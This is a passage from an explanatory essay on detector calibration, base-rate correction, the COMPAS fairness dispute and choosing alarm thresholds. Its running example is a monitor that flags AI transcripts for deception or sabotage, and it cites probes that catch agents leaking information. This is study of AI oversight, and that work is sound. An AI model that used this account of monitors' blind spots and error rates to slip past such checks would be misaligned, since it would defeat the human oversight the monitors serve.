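| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
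| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The correction never changes the order of the scores, so the ROC curve stays the same.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a correction that works for any number of states. The correction multiplies the probability of each state by its new share of the population divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a developer trains a monitor on equal numbers of harmless, deceptive and sabotaging transcripts, and the monitor rates one transcript as 20% likely to be harmless, 30% deceptive and 50% sabotaging. At a company where 90% of transcripts are harmless, 9% deceptive and 1% sabotaging, the corrected probabilities are 85%, 13% and 2%.

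Developers often train a detector on an even mix because it needs plenty of examples of the rare state. But this practice makes the corrected scores very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the developer checks 1,000 transcripts that scored 0.99 and finds that 10 are harmless, as the score implies. Because of sampling error, the real share of harmless transcripts at that score could easily be anywhere between 0.5% and 1.8%. This range hardly matters on the even mix, but at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it means the corrected probability could be anything from about 5% to 17%.

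The correction also assumes that only the base rate changes. If the company's misbehaviour is subtler, so that 36% of bad transcripts score 0.9 instead of 72%, the likelihood ratio of that score falls from 9 to 4.5. With 200 bad transcripts in 1,000, the right probability is then 53%, so the corrected score of 69% is still too high.

When the evidence is a cause of the true state, adjusting a calibrated score for a new base rate can make it wrong. In the earlier example of two towns, 10% of smokers got lung cancer in both, although the base rates were 2.8% and 5.5%, so a score of 10% for a smoker is right in either town. Someone who adjusted the score for the second town's higher base rate would tell smokers there that their risk was 18%.

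### A witness with unequal error rates

A witness's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how likely a particular answer is to be right. People often use it that way, believing whatever he says with 80% confidence if he is usually right 80% of the time. Sherry's imaginary witness recognises 50% of blue cabs and 85% of green ones, so he is right about 80% of the time in a city where 15% of cabs are blue. Of 10,000 cabs there, he calls 2,025 blue, and 750 of those are blue. He calls the other 7,975 green, and 7,225 of those are green. He is therefore right 37% of the time when he says "blue" and 91% of the time when he says "green".

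A listener who assigns both reports a probability of 0.8 is badly overconfident about "blue" and somewhat underconfident about "green". A calibration check that puts all the reports in one bin won't reveal either error, because about 80% of the reports are true. The listener has to check the two kinds of report separately.

The base rate also affects which report is more likely to be correct. If half the cabs were blue, the probability of being correct would be 0.77 for a "blue" report and only 0.63 for a "green" one, since the witness would often call blue cabs green. His overall accuracy on that mix, 67.5%, would be too low as the probability for "blue" and too high for "green".

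Sherry compares the overall figure to an average speed. A car that covers ten miles at 40 mph and returns at 60 mph averages 48 mph, because it spends longer on the slow leg. People who answer 50 have not weighted each speed by the time spent at it. Sherry suspects that people would pay more attention to the base rate if the cab problem gave the witness different success rates for the two colours, since they could no longer use one number for both.

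### Estimating the new base rate without labels

A company that has just installed a monitor may not know its own base rate. If the change is a pure base-rate shift, the company can estimate its base rate from the monitor's outputs, without labelling any new transcripts.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a pneumonia detector that a hospital trains in August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia and the detector flags roughly 0.1% of patients. In January the same detector flags 5%, so the patient population must have changed. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the real rate of pneumonia is above 5%, because a detector trained on August's patients will diagnose pneumonia too rarely in doubtful cases.

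The simplest method uses only the error rates:

1. Measure the true positive rate *t* and the false positive rate *f* on labelled cases from the old population.
2. Run the detector on the new population and record the alarm rate.
3. Find the base rate *b* that would produce this alarm rate.

The alarm rate is *bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*, so

*b* = (alarm rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Suppose the detector flags 60% of patients with pneumonia and 0.04% of patients without it, which gives an alarm rate of 0.1% in August. If the alarm rate is 5% in January, the estimated base rate is then (5% − 0.04%) / (60% − 0.04%), or 8.3%. The hospital can use the new prior odds to correct the scores.

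For a detector with many possible labels, the same method gives a set of linear equations, one for each label. Lipton and colleagues show that it works even if the detector is inaccurate or uncalibrated, as long as its outputs differ enough between states and every state appears in the labelled data. If *t* and *f* were equal, the alarm rate would be the same at any base rate, and the formula would divide by zero. When they are close, small errors in either rate cause large errors in the estimate. The estimate can even be negative if the alarm rate is below *f*, in which case Lipton and colleagues replace it with zero. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

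Saerens and colleagues propose another method, which uses the scores themselves. It relies on the fact that the average of calibrated scores in a population equals the base rate. If the company guesses the right base rate and corrects every score accordingly, the corrected scores will average out to that same base rate. The procedure, an example of what statisticians call the EM algorithm, searches for a guess that passes this test:

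1. Start with the old base rate as the guess.
2. Correct every new score, using the guess as the new base rate.
3. Average the corrected scores and use the result as the next guess.
4. Repeat until the guess stops changing.

For example, the monitor with three scores gave 208 transcripts at the company a score of 0.9, 200 a score of 0.5 and 592 a score of 0.1. The first guess at the base rate, 50%, leaves these scores unchanged, and they average 34.6%. Correcting the original scores for a base rate of 34.6% lowers the average to 27.4%. The next averages are 23.9%, 22.2% and 21.2%, and they eventually settle at 20%, the true base rate.

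Real scores give less accurate estimates of a new base rate. In their main simulation, Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on equal numbers of two kinds of artificial data, then tested them on mixtures containing 10% to 90% of one kind. When the true share was 10%, the EM estimate averaged 14.7%, and the method based on error rates gave 18.1%. At 20%, the estimates were 21.4% and 24.2%.

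The error-rate method may have done worse partly because the researchers measured the error rates on the networks' own training data, where a network usually makes fewer errors than it does on new data. Lipton and colleagues instead measure the error rates on labelled data they kept out of training.

Saerens and colleagues also tried three sets of medical data in which the true base rate was 20%, again after training on an even mix.

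| Data | EM estimate | Error-rate estimate | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

Even a rough estimate of the base rate gave most of the possible gain in accuracy, but the conditions involved were common ones. An estimate that is off by four or five percentage points is still useful when the true rate is 20%, but not when it is 0.1%.

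Correcting the scores when the base rate hasn't changed can make them slightly worse, so both papers recommend testing for a change first. If the base rate is the only thing that can change, any change in the distribution of the monitor's outputs must come from it. The company can therefore compare the outputs on old and new transcripts, and leave the scores alone if the difference is no bigger than chance would explain.

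A plain alarm rate can't show whether only the base rate has changed, because some base rate will fit any alarm rate between *f* and *t*. Scores can sometimes show this. The monitor with three scores gives a score of 0.5 to 20% of bad transcripts and 20% of harmless ones, so it should give that score to 20% of all transcripts whatever the base rate is. If the company found that 35% of its transcripts scored 0.5, something else must have changed. Lipton and colleagues suggest a general version of this check, which is to reweight the old labelled cases to the estimated base rate and then test whether they resemble the new cases.

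### Two groups with different base rates

So far the two populations have been a developer's test set and a company's traffic. They can also be two groups of people. When the same detector scores both groups, a difference between them in either kind of error rate may look like discrimination.

For a group with base rate *p*, Bayes' theorem says that the odds of an alarm being right are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio:

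precision / (1 − precision) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (true positive rate / false positive rate)

The true positive rate is one minus the miss rate, so rearranging gives

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this identity to explain a dispute about risk scores in American courts. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and the same miss rate, their false positive rates must differ.

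Suppose the base rate is 50% in one group and 30% in another, and precision and the true positive rate are both 60% in each group.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Present | 500 | 300 |
| Caught | 300 | 180 |
| False alarms | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 120 / 700 = 17% |

An innocent person in the first group is more than twice as likely to set off a false alarm as one in the second. The owner could bring both groups' false positive rates to 17% while keeping precision at 60%, but the detector would then catch only 26% of cases in the first group instead of 60%. If the owner instead gave both groups a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, precision in the second group would fall to 39%, making an alarm weaker evidence against someone in that group.

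### The COMPAS dispute

Northpointe's COMPAS program scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they were arrested for a new offence within two years. The journalists counted scores of 5 or more, which COMPAS labels medium or high risk, as predictions that a defendant would reoffend.

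| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled higher risk, and among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely to have been labelled low risk.

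Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant about the same for both groups, which the precision of 63% and 59% supports. The company's earlier study had found that COMPAS ranked defendants about equally well in each group. When one defendant reoffended and another did not, the one who reoffended had the higher score 67% of the time among Black defendants and 69% among white defendants. Other researchers found that COMPAS was calibrated by race. Its scores aren't probabilities, so this means only that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

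Both sides were right about the figures. By Chouldechova's identity, if the score had had the same precision and miss rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, with each group's base rate unchanged, the false positive rate for white defendants would have been 27%, so the difference in base rates would explain most of the gap between the actual rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. A higher cut-off would not have removed the gap. ProPublica found that when only scores of 8 or more counted as high risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants was three times that for white defendants.

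A pure base-rate shift would have produced equal error rates and higher precision for Black defendants. Instead, the rate of reoffending at each COMPAS score is about the same across groups, and more Black defendants have high scores. This resembles the two-town example, with high scores in place of smoking. It is not very surprising, because COMPAS relies on facts such as earlier arrests, which come before any new offence.

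ProPublica's figures also contain an error that affects precision much more than the other rates. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the journalists had included too many reoffenders in their data set. Its overall reoffending rate was 45.1% but should have been 36.2%. ProPublica put overall precision at 61%, but with the same error rates and a base rate of 36.2%, it would be about 52%.

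A larger doubt is whether new arrests measure reoffending well. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people than white people who commit the same offence, the true base rates may be closer together than 51% and 39%, and every rate in the table could be wrong.

### Can any score satisfy both sides?

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general form of the conflict, which doesn't depend on COMPAS or on a particular cut-off. They consider three conditions on scores that are probabilities: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the property have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't have it also have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have the same base rate or the predictions are perfect.

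The reason is short. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *x* the average score of people with the property and *y* the average score of people without it. Since calibrated scores average out to the base rate,

*px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*

and therefore

*y* / (1 − *x*) = *p* / (1 − *p*)

If both groups have the same *x* and *y*, the left-hand side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. For example, if people with the property have an average score of 0.7 in both groups, people without it must average 0.30 in a group with a base rate of 50%, but 0.13 in a group with a base rate of 30%.

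Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three fairness conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

### Which rate matters for fairness?

A judge who sees a score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, so the score needs to mean the same for everyone. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova illustrates this with a rule that gives every high-risk defendant a longer penalty. Under this rule, the average penalties for Black and white defendants who would not reoffend differ by the extra penalty times the difference in false positive rates. If a higher-risk label added six months to a defendant's penalty, ProPublica's figures would imply an average of 2.7 extra months for Black defendants who did not reoffend and 1.4 for white ones.

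Several philosophers think this difference need not be unfair. Long (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness in *Fairness in machine learning*. Hedden (2021) goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that of eleven proposed statistical conditions, only calibration within groups could be necessary for a fair prediction.

Hedden argues from a thought experiment in which everyone gets a random coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. A predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to do better, and the predictor treats nobody differently because of their room. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

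| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 coins at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 coins at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The rooms have the same base rate, but the predictor makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50/50. If the predictor is fair, unequal error rates don't by themselves make a prediction unfair. Precision also differs between the rooms, so the argument is as much an objection to Northpointe's comparison of 63% with 59% as to ProPublica's comparison of 45% with 23%. Only calibration holds in both rooms, since a score of 0.6 means a 60% chance of heads in either one.

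The example shows that equal error rates aren't always necessary for fairness. It shows less about COMPAS, as Hedden largely accepts. Rooms don't affect how coins land, but a history of oppression can affect both people's behaviour and the facts that go into their scores. He allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction may contribute to an unfair decision. In that case, he suggests, changing how courts use the scores, or the social conditions behind them, may be better than changing the scores.

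Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They argue that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints, so a condition that doesn't matter for coins may still matter for people. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues against calibration, the one condition that Hedden keeps, on the grounds that people don't regard a lack of it as unfair bias in ordinary hiring and that there is no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. It is therefore open to adjusting an algorithm's results to reduce differences in false positive rates. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, seek a compromise by replacing calibration with Spanning, a weaker condition that a score can satisfy together with equal error rates even when the base rates differ and the predictions are imperfect.

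Calibration also depends on which groups someone checks. ProPublica found that 61.2% of men whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with the same rating. A judge who reads the label the same way for both will overestimate women's risk of reoffending, even though the scores are calibrated by race. Checking more groups helps, but everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within every one.

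## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

A calibrated score gives the probability that the thing is present. The decision to raise an alarm should depend on that probability and on how much harm a false alarm or a miss would do.

Let C_miss be the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of a false alarm, and suppose for now that correct verdicts cost nothing. If a transcript has probability *p* of containing misbehaviour, passing it has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper when

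*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%.

In odds, the rule is *p* / (1 − *p*) > C_false / C_miss. The odds after seeing the evidence are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the same rule can also be written as

likelihood ratio > (C_false / C_miss) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

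The probability threshold is the same at any base rate if the scores are correct for the population. The likelihood ratio needed to justify an alarm falls as misbehaviour becomes more common.

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm and the base rate is 1 in 1,000. The probability threshold is about 0.1%, and the cut-off for the likelihood ratio is (1/1,000) × 999, or about 1. Any evidence of misbehaviour, however weak, is enough for an alarm. Only 8% of the alarms in the running example are correct, but they are well worth raising, because a typical dozen contains 11 false alarms and one real case, and missing the real case would do as much harm as 1,000 false alarms.

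| Policy for 1,000,000 transcripts | Misses | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarm | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Alarm on everything | 0 | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Use the monitor | 100 | 9,990 | 109,990 |

If a miss were only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor's mistakes would do as much harm as 10,990 false alarms, while having no monitor would do as much harm as 10,000. This monitor is worth using if a miss is between about 11 and 9,890 times as bad as a false alarm. Above that range, even the transcripts it passes are too risky to leave unread.

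### What counts as a cost?

Correct verdicts can also lead to harm, so the threshold depends on the difference between the harm from an alarm and the harm from silence in each true state. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) applies this to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The paper estimates that 95% of women with an undetected cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of women whose cancer is detected, so detection prevents these outcomes in 80 of every 100 women with cancer. Unnecessary surgery causes severe complications in 5 of every 100 women. The threshold for surgery is therefore a probability of 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

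A threshold of 31% would have produced the fewest mistakes in their data. The next table applies their error rates and costs to 1,000 women, 410 of whom have cancer.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | Extra deaths and severe illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 18 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 44 |

The lower threshold makes about 100 more mistakes but does less than half the harm.

The harm from an error can also differ from case to case. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve credit card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above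 40%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 4%. Similarly, a monitor could have a lower threshold for an AI system that can delete a company's database than for one that can only draft emails.

The cost of a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) considers a language model that drafts replies to customers. An error that reaches a customer costs $50, and having a senior employee check a correct draft costs $0.42, so a draft is worth checking if it has more than a 0.8% chance of containing an error. At the assumed error rate of 2%, a company without a monitor should check every draft. The monitor saves money by identifying drafts that can be sent unchecked. When the assumed error rate rose to 20%, the cheapest option was a more sensitive monitor that flagged a draft if either of two detectors did.

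False alarms do more harm if they interfere with good work. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) describes tests in which a flag made a language model reconsider its reasoning, which corrected some faulty steps but also disrupted some sound ones. The precision at which the gains equalled the losses varied widely between models and settings. In one case it was 20.5%, but the researchers regard this as optimistic because the flag always marked the exact wrong step. Alarms that were right 8% of the time would do more harm than good in that case.

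Stopping an AI agent calls for a stricter threshold still. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on agents that sometimes leaked information. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls, 59% of episodes had at least one flag, because each episode contains many calls. That might be acceptable if each flag only sends one call to a reviewer, but not if it shuts down the agent. A threshold strict enough for shutting down agents flagged 0.1% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak, but it caught 26% of leaking episodes by the first leak.

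If a second opinion is easy to get, a detector can have two thresholds. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Requests with low scores passed, those with high scores set off an alarm, and a language model classified those in between. Sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. A second opinion is worth getting only if it could change the decision, which is most likely when the first score is borderline.

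### When reviewers can read only so many alarms

The cost rule treats each transcript separately. If reviewers have time for only 500 transcripts in every million, the decisions are no longer independent, because reading one transcript means leaving another unread.

We can compare the monitor in the running example with the stricter one from earlier, which catches 50% of misbehaviour and alarms on 0.1% of harmless transcripts. The base rate is 0.1%, and reviewers pick 500 alarms at random.

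| | Running example | Stricter monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per million transcripts | 10,890 | 1,499 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 33.4% |
| Cases found if reviewers read every alarm | 900 | 500 |
| Cases found if reviewers read 500 alarms | 41 | 167 |

If there are unlimited reviewers and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the monitor in the running example is much better than the stricter one. If reviewers can do only 500 readings, the stricter monitor finds four times as many cases.

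If the monitor gives scores, reviewers should start with the highest and stop when their time runs out. The threshold is then the score of the last transcript they read, and the cost ratio no longer affects it. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging detectors in this situation by precision among the top *K* cases, where *K* is the number that people can act on. Ranking detectors by the share of all real cases found in the top *K* gives the same order, since both measures divide the same count by a fixed number.

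A fixed review budget can move the threshold in the wrong direction. If misbehaviour becomes ten times as common, the cost rule lowers the likelihood ratio needed for an alarm. But more transcripts now have high scores, so reviewers run out of time at a higher score, which raises the threshold.

The cost rule can still show whether the budget is too small. Suppose the last transcript reviewers have time to read has a 5% chance of containing misbehaviour, and a miss costs as much as 1,000 readings. Reading another transcript like it would save about 50 times its cost on average, so the company should hire more reviewers.

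### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, which moves the detector up and to the right along its ROC curve. The expected cost per case is

base rate × miss rate × C_miss + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate × C_false

Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra unit of false positive rate buys enough true positive rate. The exchange rate is the slope of the curve, and the break-even slope is

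(C_false / C_miss) × (1 − base rate) / base rate

At the best threshold, the slope of the ROC curve equals the cut-off for the likelihood ratio, because the slope at any threshold is the likelihood ratio of a score exactly at that threshold. If the target is rare or false alarms are especially harmful, the best threshold is on a steep part of the curve, near the bottom left. It is on a flatter part, further to the right, if misses are especially harmful.

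The next table shows the best threshold for four cost ratios at a base rate of 0.1%. It assumes the scores in the running example follow two normal curves with equal spread. With a d′ of 3.6, these curves fit the example's error rates.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Slope | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 46% | 0.01% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.9 | 70% | 0.10% | 40% |
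| 100 | 9.99 | 88% | 0.73% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 96% | 3.6% | 2.6% |

The monitor's actual threshold, which gives a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, would be the best choice if a miss were about as bad as 150 false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the developer should lower the threshold, even though precision would fall from 8.3% to 2.6%.

The choice of threshold depends on whether the weakest alarms are worth raising, and precision doesn't show this because it is an average over all alarms. At the actual threshold, the alarms as a group have a likelihood ratio of 90, but a transcript that only just sets off an alarm has a ratio of 6.6 and a 0.7% chance of containing misbehaviour.

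Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with the largest weight on false alarms about ordinary traffic. They could have chosen this weighting even if they considered a miss worse than a false alarm, because the weights also depend on how common harmful requests are. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the false positive rate should have about ten times the weight of the miss rate.

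The probability form of the rule works only if the scores are calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested ADNEX on 894 women, who had 23% more cancers than it predicted. If a miss is counted as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the rule gives a threshold of 10%, but a threshold of 6% gave the lowest weighted total of errors. Elkan recommends testing thresholds on labelled cases when a detector ranks cases well but gives probabilities that are too extreme.

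Some developers change the mix of training examples instead, so that a standard threshold of 50% gives the decisions they want. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, they keep only one in 1,000 of the harmless examples. Elkan derived the general formula but advises against using it with standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, because changing the mix has little effect on the classifiers those methods produce. It is simpler to train on the original data and move the threshold.

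### Fixing the false positive rate instead

A developer who doesn't know the base rate or can't quantify the harm of a miss can't use the cost rule directly. They can instead use the Neyman-Pearson approach, which sets a maximum false positive rate and then makes the true positive rate as high as possible within that limit.

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best detector under such a limit raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio is above a cut-off, chosen so that the false positive rate just reaches the limit. The likelihood ratio is the gain in true positive rate per unit of added false positive rate, so the developer should flag the cases with the highest ratios first. The cost rule ranks cases in the same order and differs only in its cut-off.

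*Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) recommends limiting one error rate and minimising the other when avoiding the first kind of error is essential, even at the expense of the second. This approach is also useful when the base rate is unpredictable, for example because attackers decide when to attack. If misbehaviour is rare, limiting the false positive rate also roughly limits the reviewers' workload. A false positive rate of 1% means about 10,000 false alarms per million transcripts, whether 100 or 1,000 of them contain misbehaviour.

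A fixed limit on the false alarm rate implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and that judgment changes with the base rate. For the monitor with normally distributed scores, a limit of 1% is the best choice at a base rate of 0.1% if a miss is 150 times as bad as a false alarm. At a base rate of 1%, the same limit is best only if a miss is 15 times as bad. If the harm from a miss hasn't changed, the developer should have relaxed the limit as the base rate rose.

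The limit can also apply to misses, as in *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020). *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) reports results this way for probes that look for mistakes in how language models use tools. When set to catch 90% of mistakes, the probes also flagged an average of about 34% of correct tool calls for models with 70 billion parameters and 50% to 60% for models with about 8 billion. These results illustrate an objection from Van Calster and colleagues that a demand such as "at least 90% sensitivity" sounds reasonable but can require very different thresholds, depending on the specificity and the base rate.

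*Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for rare events, warns that because of sampling error, a threshold that meets the error limit on test data may fail to meet it in the population. Suppose a developer wants a false positive rate of at most 1% and picks a threshold at which 10 of 1,000 harmless test transcripts set off an alarm. There is roughly an even chance that the true rate is above 1%. To be 95% sure of meeting the limit, the developer would need to choose a threshold at which only four of the 1,000 set off an alarm.

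### What do the summary numbers assume?

People often compare detectors by a single number instead of a pair of error rates. Each such number depends on assumptions about the base rate and how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if nobody states them.

| Measure | What it is | Base rate | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of correct verdicts | The test set's | Equal |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the true positive and true negative rates | Half and half | Equal |
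| Youden's J | True positive rate minus false positive rate | Half and half | Equal |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate | The test set's | Depend on the detector |
| Area under the ROC curve | Chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one | None | A mixture that nobody chooses |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Average precision as the true positive rate goes from 0 to 1 | The test set's | A mixture that favours high scores |
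| Net benefit | True positives minus weighted false positives, per case | The test set's | The user's choice |

Youden's J is the index that Peirce proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts. It ranks detectors in the same order as balanced accuracy, because it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. Choosing a threshold by either measure treats a miss as (1 − base rate) / base rate times as bad as a false alarm, which is 4 times at a base rate of 20% and 999 times at 0.1%. J therefore happens to suit the example in which a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms.

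F1 has a stranger assumption. It equals

2 × true positives / (number of positive cases + number of alarms)

One more alarm with probability *p* of being right adds 2*p*, on average, to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. For a detector with an F1 of 0.8, this threshold is 40%, as if a miss were 1.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. For one with an F1 of 0.2, it is 10%, as if a miss were nine times as harmful. Maximizing F1 therefore gives less weight to a miss when the detector is better, even though the miss is just as harmful.

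F1 also ignores true negatives, so it depends on which state counts as positive. The monitor in the running example has an F1 of 0.15 for finding misbehaviour and 0.99 for finding harmless transcripts. Van Calster and colleagues checked whether each of 32 measures rewards correct probabilities, and whether it either measures purely statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of misclassification. Only F1 failed both tests.

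Net benefit makes the user choose the costs. At a probability threshold *t*, it is

true positives / cases − (false positives / cases) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX identified 414 of the 434 malignant tumours in Van Calster and colleagues' data and raised 164 false alarms. When each missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, its net benefit was (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44. Recommending advanced surgery for all 894 women would have had a net benefit of 0.43. Compared with that, ADNEX spared 296 women unnecessary surgery but missed 20 cancers, which is only a small improvement, although the area under its ROC curve was an impressive 0.91.

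Net benefit is normally calculated on the assumption that everyone above the threshold can be treated. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers adapt the calculation to cases where resources are limited, such as a hospital with only a few free intensive-care beds.

A developer who is unsure how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can average over a range of ratios. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), gives equal weight to every threshold from 0 to 100%. If a miss is between 100 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the relevant thresholds run from about 0.1% to 1%, so more than 99% of the weight is on irrelevant thresholds. Flores and colleagues therefore propose versions of the score that cover only a plausible range. In their survey of 2,610 papers from three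 conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences, followed by the area under the ROC curve.

### Equal areas, different detectors

Two detectors can have the same area under the ROC curve and perform very differently at the threshold that matters. Suppose both detectors' scores for harmless behaviour are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Detector A's scores for misbehaviour have mean 5.20 and standard deviation 3, so many are far above any harmless score, but some are low. Detector B's scores for misbehaviour have mean 1.84 and standard deviation 0.5, so nearly all are slightly above the harmless mean. Both detectors have an area under the ROC curve of 0.95.

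| False positive rate | A's true positive rate | B's true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 76% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 83% | 16% |
| 10% | 90% | 87% |
| 20% | 93% | 98% |

In a million transcripts with 1,000 cases of misbehaviour, both detectors would raise 999 false alarms at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but A would catch 759 cases and B would catch six. The area under the full ROC curve barely reflects this difference because it averages the true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, and rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of that range.

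### ROC or precision-recall curves for rare events?

The usual advice for rare events is to plot precision against the true positive rate, or recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* makes this case with simulations. A false positive rate of 1% looks excellent on an ROC curve, but a precision-recall curve shows that only 8% of the monitor's alarms are right. The precision-recall curve would also immediately separate A from B, since at a false positive rate of 0.1% A's precision is 43% and B's is 0.6%.

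Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve hides nothing, because anyone who knows the base rate can calculate precision from it. In their simulations, they set the share of positive cases to 1%, 10% or 50% and kept the distribution of detector scores for each true state the same. The area under the ROC curve didn't change, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. Subtracting the base rate from the precision-recall area, or dividing by it, didn't remove the effect. A precision-recall area from one population is therefore a poor guide to the area in a population with a different base rate.

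McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better for rare events. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

McDermott and colleagues also proved that the ROC area gives all false positives equal weight, while the precision-recall area divides the weight by the alarm rate at each threshold. In the precision-recall area, a false positive at a threshold that flags 1% of cases therefore counts ten times as much as one at a threshold that flags 10%. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are worse than misses, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive trials. They recommend the ROC area when misses are worse, because the threshold will then be low.

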